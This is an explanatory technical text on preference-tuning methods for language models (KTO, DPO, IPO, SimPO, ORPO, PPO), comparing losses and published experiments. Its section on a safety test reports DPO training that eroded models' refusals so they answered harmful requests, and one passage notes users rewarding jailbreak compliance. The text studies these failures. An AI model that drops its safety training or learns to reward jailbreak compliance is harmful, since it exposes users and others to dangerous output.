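In the DPO example, the log-ratios were 2 for the fuller beach summary and −2 for the shorter one. Suppose one user gave the fuller summary a thumbs-up and another gave the shorter one a thumbs-down. With $\beta = 0.1$, equal weights and $z_0 = 1$, the losses are as follows.

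| Response | Log-ratio | Gain over the reference point | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller summary (good) | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | σ(0.1) = 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Shorter summary (bad) | −2 | 1 − (−2) = 3 | σ(0.3) = 0.574 | 0.426 |

Before training, both log-ratios and $z_0$ are 0, so each loss is 0.5. Neither calculation uses the other response, so the bad example could be the laptop summary instead.

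If the policy became more likely to write summaries of every kind, the fuller summary's log-ratio might rise to 4 and $z_0$ to 3. The gain would still be 1 and the loss still 0.475. To reduce the loss, the policy has to make the good response more likely relative to typical text.

### When bad labels outnumber good ones

People may complain more often than they praise. With $n_D$ good examples and $n_U$ bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

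$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

With 1,000 good examples and 10,000 bad ones, $\lambda_U$ can stay at 1 and $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. The good examples then have at least as much total weight as the bad ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. The team found this range by experiment and suggests giving bad examples more weight for tasks like preventing toxic answers, where avoiding harm matters more.

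The weights also change what counts as a good response. Suppose many users label the same response and disagree. With equal weights, KTO makes the response more likely if more than half of the labels are good. With $\lambda_D = 10$, the threshold falls to one label in eleven, which is the average share of good labels in this dataset. KTO therefore promotes any response with an above-average share of good labels, even if most users dislike it.

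### Experiments with split pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly trained KTO on existing preference pairs, treating the chosen response as good and the rejected one as bad. This allowed a direct comparison with DPO on the same text. They tested four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with responses from the dataset.

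After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO did about equally well at all sizes. Without it, KTO did better than DPO on the Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO models trained without supervised fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. The two largest Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO.

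The team then tested whether KTO was benefiting from the pairing. They discarded up to 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B, so that most bad examples no longer had a matching good one, and set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33. KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs.

Another test on Mistral-7B used only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO with all the responses and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the test shows that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it is better than DPO. Human judges saw a larger, significant difference between DPO and KTO trained on all the responses. In 214 comparisons for each method, they preferred KTO's answers to those in the dataset 72.9% of the time, and DPO's 62.1% of the time.

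The largest gain came from training the supervised version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback. The table shows each model's accuracy on GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of difficult reasoning tasks).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised version only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
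| KTO with $z_0$ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a DPO-like curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with $\lambda_D = 2$ | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Replacing KTO's S-shaped curve with $\log\sigma$, the curve in DPO's loss, removed most of the gain on GSM8K. So the way KTO weights examples seems to matter more here than whether the responses come in pairs. But doubling $\lambda_D$ lowered the score on the same test by 10.5 points, which is most of KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO. Because the lead depends so heavily on one setting, it may not appear with another model or dataset. KTO also did worse than DPO on a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 31.2 to DPO's 36.5.

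Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), a rival method for single labels, uses a curve like DPO's and trains the implicit reward to classify responses as good or bad. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that BCO's loss is an upper bound on DPO's, so reducing it also limits DPO's loss, and that difficult examples continue to influence training. Ethayarajh and colleagues' result with the DPO-like curve is a reason for caution about BCO, though they did not test it.

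### Comparing methods at the same learning rate

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate affected results more than any other setting, and that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. For models with about 8 billion parameters, they recommend starting KTO at $5\times10^{-6}$, compared with DPO's default of $5\times10^{-7}$. However, they ran most of their comparisons at DPO's default rate.

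KTO thus did well at a learning rate that its developers consider too low for it, and it might have done better at a higher one. DPO may not have been at its best either. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested a dense grid of settings and found that DPO's best learning rate changes with model size and that good settings for one dataset do not carry over to another. A shared learning rate can therefore favour either method, a problem that also affects Hugging Face's comparison. A fairer test would give each method the same number of attempts to find a good rate.

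Later work has often used the same learning rate for DPO and KTO. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained both at $5\times10^{-8}$, a hundredth of the recommended starting rate for KTO.

### Contradictory labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues also claim that KTO handles disagreement better than DPO. They prove that, in the worst case, DPO's best policy can favour an answer that most people reject, while KTO's updates favour the majority's answer.

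Suppose 60% of people prefer the fuller beach summary and 40% the shorter one. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best margin is $\ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1$, or about 4.05. Training therefore multiplies the odds of writing the fuller summary rather than the shorter one by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. If the reference model is more than 58 times as likely to write the shorter summary as the fuller one, the trained policy will still write it more often, even though most people prefer the other.

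A ratio of 58 to 1 is common for whole responses. If tokens average a log-probability of −1.4, three more tokens lower a summary's log-probability by 4.2. The reference model could favour the shorter summary by that much just because it is shorter. With $\beta = 0.5$, a ratio of 2.25 to 1 would be enough.

Even so, DPO has moved the model toward the majority's answer in this example, multiplying that answer's odds against the other one by 58. The penalty for leaving the reference model prevents a larger shift.

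If the two summaries are the only possible responses and $\lambda_D = \lambda_U$, every KTO update, whatever its size, makes the fuller summary more likely relative to the shorter one. With enough training, the policy would therefore almost always write the fuller summary, whether 60% or 51% of people prefer it. DPO's updates also favor the fuller summary, but only until they reach the best margin. If 60% of people prefer the fuller summary, $\beta = 1$, and the reference model writes each summary half the time, DPO's best policy would write the fuller one 60% of the time.

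KTO therefore avoids the worst case by giving the minority's preference no lasting influence. It also brings back a version of the problem that IPO was meant to solve, because $\beta$ changes the speed of training but not its final result. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends KTO when the feedback consists of good and bad labels, especially if one kind is much more common. For preference pairs, the paper predicts that DPO will work better if the data contain little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may ignore difficult examples that it should learn from. A smaller $\beta$ and more passes over the data can reduce that risk. The paper predicts that KTO will do better on noisy pairs, and suggests that this is why it did well on public datasets,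 which combine the judgements of many people.

### Tests by other groups

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K problems, then tested them on new GSM8K problems. All methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and those with a $\beta$ parameter used $\beta = 0.1$.

| Model size | DPO accuracy | KTO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
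| 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 15.3% |
| 7 billion | 83.9% | 80.2% |

The 3-billion-parameter models scored poorly mainly because they didn't put their answers in the required format. In a separate test with five random seeds at 1.5 billion parameters, KTO led by 0.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of these results comes close to the 13.5-point gain with Zephyr on the same benchmark. The learning rate was twice DPO's usual default and a fifth of the one recommended for KTO, so the small deficit at 7 billion parameters doesn't settle which method is better.

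*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) adapted KTO to image generators and trained Stable Diffusion on about 238,000 good images and 691,000 bad ones. People generally preferred the resulting images to those from a version trained with DPO. The labels came from comparisons, since an image counted as good if anyone had ever preferred it to another. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) also split pairs into separate examples to train a medical chatbot, labelling doctors' original replies as bad and more soothing versions as good. Projects like these could have used DPO, so they don't test KTO's main practical advantage.

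For *MR-ALIGN* (2025), Wang, Xu and colleagues trained models on data with no natural pairs. They had Qwen3-8B answer factual questions with and without written reasoning. They labeled the reasoning good if the model was right only with it, and bad if the model was right only without it. The 4,830 good examples and 2,143 bad ones came from different questions.

On one set of factual questions, KTO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 35.5%, compared with 34.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 34.1% for the original model. Qwen3-4B got slightly worse with either method. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 2.9% to 8.5% with KTO and to 10.9% with supervised fine-tuning. KTO can learn from unpaired data, but in this test the bad examples did not reliably give it an advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates good examples.

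*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) comes closest to testing KTO as it was meant to be used. Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini read real chat logs and infer from each user's next message whether the previous answer had been good or bad. Training on these labels with KTO raised Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of short test conversations, from 3.1 to between 3.9 and 5.1 out of 10, depending on the logs used. Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its score on WildBench, a harder set of real user requests, fell from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3.

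These labels were much less reliable than actual clicks would be. When the researchers labelled some conversations by hand as containing positive, negative or no feedback, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them only 55% of the time. Having more labels may partly compensate for the weakness of single judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that reward models trained on unpaired thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels did worse than those trained on pairs, but the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

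However, a larger dataset would not correct for what users choose to reward. Liu and colleagues found that messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, including attempts to get around its safety training, and KTO would treat each of those answers as a good example.

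## What can go wrong when a model learns from fixed pairs?

DPO and IPO train only on recorded responses, so the loss can fall steadily while the model becomes less likely to produce the chosen responses, its answers get longer or their quality declines.

### When the chosen response loses probability

DPO and IPO control only the margin between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, so the chosen response can lose probability during training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the beach pair has a DPO loss of 0.513 whether those log-ratios are 2 and −2 or −2 and −6. In the second case, the chosen summary is only 0.14 times as likely as before training, and the lost probability goes to other responses.

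Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Earlier papers had blamed limited model capacity, many training examples or tokens, or the preceding supervised fine-tuning. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues used DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed.

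| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token before DPO | Lowest during DPO | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |

The figures are averages over ten runs with different prompts. The first row is harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes". But in the last two rows, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say yes. Models that skipped supervised fine-tuning and models trained with IPO behaved similarly.

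This happens because of how a model chooses a token. It computes an internal vector from the text so far, and each token in its vocabulary also has a vector. The inner product of the two is the token's raw score, which the softmax function converts into a probability. DPO shifts the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors had only one dimension, with "Never" (rejected) at −2, "No" (chosen) at −1 and "Yes" at 1. "No" minus "Never" is 1, so the internal vector moves in the positive direction. A shift of one unit lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but raises that of "Yes" by 1. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

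Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes the token vectors as well. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the internal vectors. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the positions in the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The theory predicts that pairs with higher scores will cause more displacement. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models separately on five groups of 512 pairs, each from a different point in the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

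*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests a related cause. An update on one pair also raised the likelihood of responses similar to the chosen one but barely affected unrelated ones. If updates spread to similar text, lowering the likelihood of a rejected response can also lower the likelihood of a chosen response that resembles it.

### A safety test that backfired

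Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every training prompt from the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench. A judge model identified the refusals, which were preferred over answers that complied. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one.

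After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The models gave harmful answers to some prompts for which they had originally written two refusals. The pairs came from the models themselves, so unfamiliar text from other models can't explain the result.

One fix is to add a supervised term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the loss, so that it depends on the chosen response's own probability as well as on the margin. In the beach example, log-ratios of −2 and −6 would then give a loss $4\lambda$ higher than 2 and −2. This term prevented the drop in refusals, but DPO raised the refusal rate more when the team instead kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when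 they kept more.

This is strong evidence that DPO can undo safety training, although the set-up was unusually prone to it because so many pairs contained two refusals. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many projects, so displacement is probably often harmless there.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identify another cause, which depends on the rejected response's initial probability. When training makes one token less likely, the softmax gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The table shows one such step for a four-token vocabulary, with a step size of 1.

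| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering the probability of token D, which was already unlikely, also lowers B and C, and A gains ten points. Lowering A, the most likely token, raises all the others. Responses written by people or other models are often unlikely under the policy, so using them as the rejected responses tends to have the first effect. This is one argument for training on fresh responses from the policy itself.

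To look for squeezing in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the recorded responses, their paraphrases and several kinds of unrelated text all became less likely. The tokens that were already most likely at each position became more so, and their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). This may be why models trained for too long with DPO repeat themselves. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern with pairs of computer programs.

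Ren and Sutherland's counterintuitive fix is to first fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse than one fine-tuned on chosen responses alone. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers 69% of the time and Claude 60%. After six epochs, Claude preferred them only 54% of the time, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

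Other fixes push the rejected response down less strongly. *MaPPO* (2025) does this using prior knowledge about the responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle both images and text, supports this approach. It attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from the preferred ones, because DPO's gradient weight doesn't shrink enough for them.

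### Is a falling probability always bad?

Some decline in the chosen responses' probability is expected. If developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses resemble samples from it, and their average log-ratio is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

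This average is 0 at the start and becomes negative as soon as the policy's distribution changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares it with GPT-4's judgements of the policy's answers. As the average fell, the answers first improved and later got worse. The timing can vary, since *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which the probability of the chosen responses rose slowly before it declined.

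A moderate fall is therefore weak evidence of a problem. The refusal experiment was alarming because harmful answers replaced the refusals. The researchers could discover this only by having the model generate text. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that discuss the problem.

### A lower loss with the wrong ranking

As noted in the comparison with KTO, a policy trained with DPO can still favour the rejected response if the reference model favoured it strongly, even after the loss has fallen. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen summary a log-probability of −52 and the rejected one −42. Once the margin reaches 4, the loss is again 0.513, but the policy is still $e^6$, or about 400, times as likely to write the rejected summary as the chosen one.

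Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculate how low the loss must go. Let $c$ be the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model minus the chosen one's. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l) \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Here $c$ is 10, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss must fall to 0.313. If the chosen response is 30 tokens longer than the rejected one and every token has a log-probability of −1.4, then $c$ is 42 and the loss must fall to 0.015.

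A model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher probability. On AlpacaFarm's validation data, this was 42% for Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, two open models trained with DPO. Llama-2-7B-chat, trained with RLHF, scored 40%, so the problem is not specific to offline losses. These figures are below 50% partly because chosen responses are usually longer and therefore less probable. When adjusted for length by using the average log-probability per token, all three models scored 53% or 54%. Chen and colleagues estimate that perfect training on the true preferences would typically have raised the unadjusted accuracy to about 99%.

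They also trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on Anthropic's preference data and tracked individual pairs. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because DPO widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

Low ranking accuracy is less damaging than it sounds, because users read new answers from the model and never ask it to choose between two old ones. In one Pythia-2.8B run, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's answers rose together early on, but then accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found little or no relation between the win rate and the share of pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly. To decide which version of a model to keep, a developer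 has to generate answers and have someone judge them.

### Learning length instead of quality

If labellers usually choose the longer response, a policy can lower its loss by making long responses more likely, whether or not they are better. Earlier work on DPO found that responses kept getting longer during training even after their win rate stopped improving.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examines how well response length explains the log-ratios of a model's own responses. Length explained much more of the variation in a 1-billion-parameter model than in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It also explained more when a high $\beta$ kept the policy close to the reference model. The researchers hypothesize that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to move, relies on the simplest pattern in the data.

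One repair, R-DPO, adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the quantity inside DPO's $\sigma$, where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen response is 30 tokens longer, this adds 0.3, and the pair's initial gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.43. If the chosen response is 30 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.57. Pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer therefore have more influence on training.

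Applying this correction to Pythia-2.8B improved win rates adjusted for length. But quality still declined as the policy moved far from the reference model, and the decline may have been worse than with ordinary DPO.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation also affects losses that use no separate reward model. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a team that included two of DPO's original developers trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$ each. As policies moved further from the reference model, GPT-4's ratings of their summaries rose and then fell. With a weak pull towards the reference model, the ratings peaked in most runs after a quarter of the first epoch.

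The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same setting, and the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model showed little or no decline. This is better evidence for IPO's target margin than Azar and colleagues' small bandit experiments. The researchers saw similar declines with a Gemma model and with Anthropic's dialogue data, but did not test models larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

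They attribute this to the gap already seen with IPO, where the loss doesn't limit how much probability goes to responses outside the data. To show this, they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair to choose paths through a branching tree. With all three losses, the recorded paths lost probability, and a substantial amount went to paths outside the data. In PPO, the reward model would at least have scored those paths when the policy tried them, even if badly.

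### SimPO and ORPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model and score each response by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The score is divided by length because, without a reference model, longer responses would otherwise start with lower scores. At a log-probability of −1.4 per token, a 40-token response totals −56 and a 20-token response totals −28, but their averages are equal. Because the score no longer depends on a reference model, a low loss means that the policy gives the chosen response the higher average. With DPO, the policy gave the rejected response the higher average in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly.

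SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the average log-probabilities per token must differ by 0.5 to reach it. A wider gap always lowers SimPO's loss, whereas IPO's loss rises once the gap passes its target. Raising $\gamma$ also tended to make the chosen responses less likely, so SimPO does not prevent displacement. The answers improved at first as $\gamma$ rose, then got worse.

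The team tested these changes separately on a Mistral-7B model using AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts win rates for length. GPT-4 Turbo judges the model's answers to 805 questions against GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. SimPO scored 21.5%, compared with 16.8% without the target margin and 11.9% without length normalisation. The version without length normalisation wrote long, repetitive text.

SimPO ran about 20% faster than an ordinary DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory, though DPO can match the memory saving by running the reference model in advance. But SimPO lacks DPO's explicit pull towards the reference model. Meng and colleagues report that a low learning rate and varied data still kept the policy fairly close to the reference model in their runs, but they warn that the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

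ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in 2024, also needs no reference model. It combines supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning in one loss. If $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

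The first term of ORPO's loss trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and the second raises that response's odds relative to the rejected one. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that ORPO and SimPO both use length normalisation. ORPO can start from a model without supervised fine-tuning, but Meng and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning first, which removes part of ORPO's appeal.

### Does the loss matter more than the data?

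Meng and colleagues compared nine losses in four set-ups. In the two "Base" set-ups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves, then trained it on UltraFeedback's recorded pairs. In the two "Instruct" set-ups, they started from a finished chat model, had it write five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates for seven of the losses, including CPO, a version of DPO with no reference model and an added supervised term.

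| Loss | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

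SimPO's developers ran this test, so it is independent for ORPO, CPO and R-DPO but not for SimPO. Of those three, only R-DPO roughly matched or beat DPO. The developers say they tuned every method thoroughly, which makes the comparison fairer than one at a shared learning rate, but other groups still need to confirm the result. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. In one set-up, CPO narrowly beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, possibly because CPO's answers were about 50% longer and Arena-Hard has no length penalty. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, the methods were hard to tell apart.

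Measured by improvement over the starting model, the choice of loss matters at least as much as the set-up. DPO's gain ranges from 6.7 to 14.3 points across the four set-ups, while in the first column alone, the gain ranges from 1.4 points with CPO to 13.1 with SimPO. DPO's raw score varies by 25 points across the set-ups, compared with at most about 16 points between losses in any one column, but the starting models already differ by 20 points. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the dataset because the Base and Instruct set-ups differ in both the starting model and the pairs.

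The evidence points more clearly to the data as the cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues saw it with both DPO and IPO, and with DPO the refusal rate could rise or fall depending on which pairs they kept. Better labels can also help without a change to the loss. Meng and colleagues got significantly better results from SimPO when a stronger reward model ranked the generated responses. They used that reward model to train Gemma-2-9B-it, which rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

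## Do offline losses match PPO in like-for-like tests?

The 2023 experiments couldn't settle whether DPO matches PPO, because the team that proposed DPO also tuned the PPO baseline. A fair test gives both methods the same starting model and the same labelled preferences, puts similar effort into tuning each, and uses one judge for both, preferably one that neither method trained against. Tuning effort is the hardest of these to equalise, since PPO has far more settings. No test can hold everything fixed, because PPO also learns from responses it generates during training, which DPO does not use.

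Several groups have run such tests since 2024. PPO usually wins, by a little on chat and by a lot on some programming tasks. Much of its advantage seems to come from training on responses the model generates during training, which a modified form of DPO can do too.

### How much the algorithm matters next to the data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, changed one part of preference tuning at a time. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, an open model made by supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2. They scored each trained model on 11 benchmarks covering factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

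They first ran DPO on 14 preference datasets. The starting model averaged 56.8 across the six categories, and the trained models averaged between 51.5 and 61.0. Training on users' votes from the Chatbot Arena website gave the lowest average and cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Training on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored answers on several separate qualities, gave the highest. When they chose the winner in each UltraFeedback pair by GPT-4's single overall score instead of the average of the separate scores, the result fell from 61.0 to 60.3.

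The team then trained DPO and PPO on five of these datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. PPO had the higher average with all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Its mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant but no larger than the gain from changing how GPT-4's scores were combined.

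The table follows the successive changes that led to the best model.

| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback instead of Anthropic's dialogue data | 58.1 | 61.0 |
| PPO instead of DPO, both on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| A 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 13-billion one | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| More maths and coding prompts for PPO | 62.8 | 62.4 |

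The larger reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems from 53% to 58% and changed little else. Reward models that scored better didn't reliably produce better policies. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of datasets raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it averaged only 61.6. Extra prompts helped when they closely matched the test. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best model reached 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% before preference tuning.

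The gap was similar when the team started from Llama 3 8B. PPO beat DPO by 0.8 points with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and by 1.7 with a 70-billion-parameter one. But PPO could still go badly wrong, even for an experienced team. Adding the maths and coding prompts to the run with the larger reward model lowered its average from 65.8 to 58.9, which is worse than the model without preference tuning.

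Ivison and colleagues put reasonably balanced effort into tuning DPO and PPO. In pilot runs on two datasets, they tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and four KL coefficients and several batch sizes for PPO. DPO took nine hours on UltraFeedback, while PPO took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model.

Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Answering 512 prompts at once instead of 64 cut a run from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, about level with DPO. The slower run's set-up scored 62.2 in the main comparison, so a difference of half a point may mean very little.

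### The case for well-tuned PPO

In early 2024, the best-known chatbots relied on PPO, while DPO produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected that academic PPO runs were poorly tuned. They tested this on APPS, a collection of programming problems, with a fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama. This model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts.

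Training it with a basic version of PPO lowered the figure to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the same three changes raised the score given by a separate reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718. So these changes determined whether PPO helped or hurt on code, but made little difference on dialogue.

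Xu and colleagues then compared PPO with ordinary DPO and iterative DPO. Iterative DPO repeatedly has the model write new responses, labels them, and trains the model on the resulting pairs. The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved by the 34-billion-parameter models. For CodeContests, a harder set of problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten.

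| Test | Before preference tuning | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6 | not tested | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS, competition level | 3.9 | not tested | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| CodeContests | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

PPO's lead is large, but these experiments differed from ordinary RLHF. The reward was 10 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, so PPO didn't have to cope with the errors of a learned reward model. The DPO model that scored zero had begun to write meaningless code, which looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what DPO can do. The APPS data for iterative DPO also had a weakness. When the starting model wrote no correct program, as often happened, the team used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, even though the model might never have written anything like it. PPO's advantage also depended on model size.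 The 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved 29.4% of introductory problems after PPO, slightly fewer than the 30.0% it solved before preference tuning.

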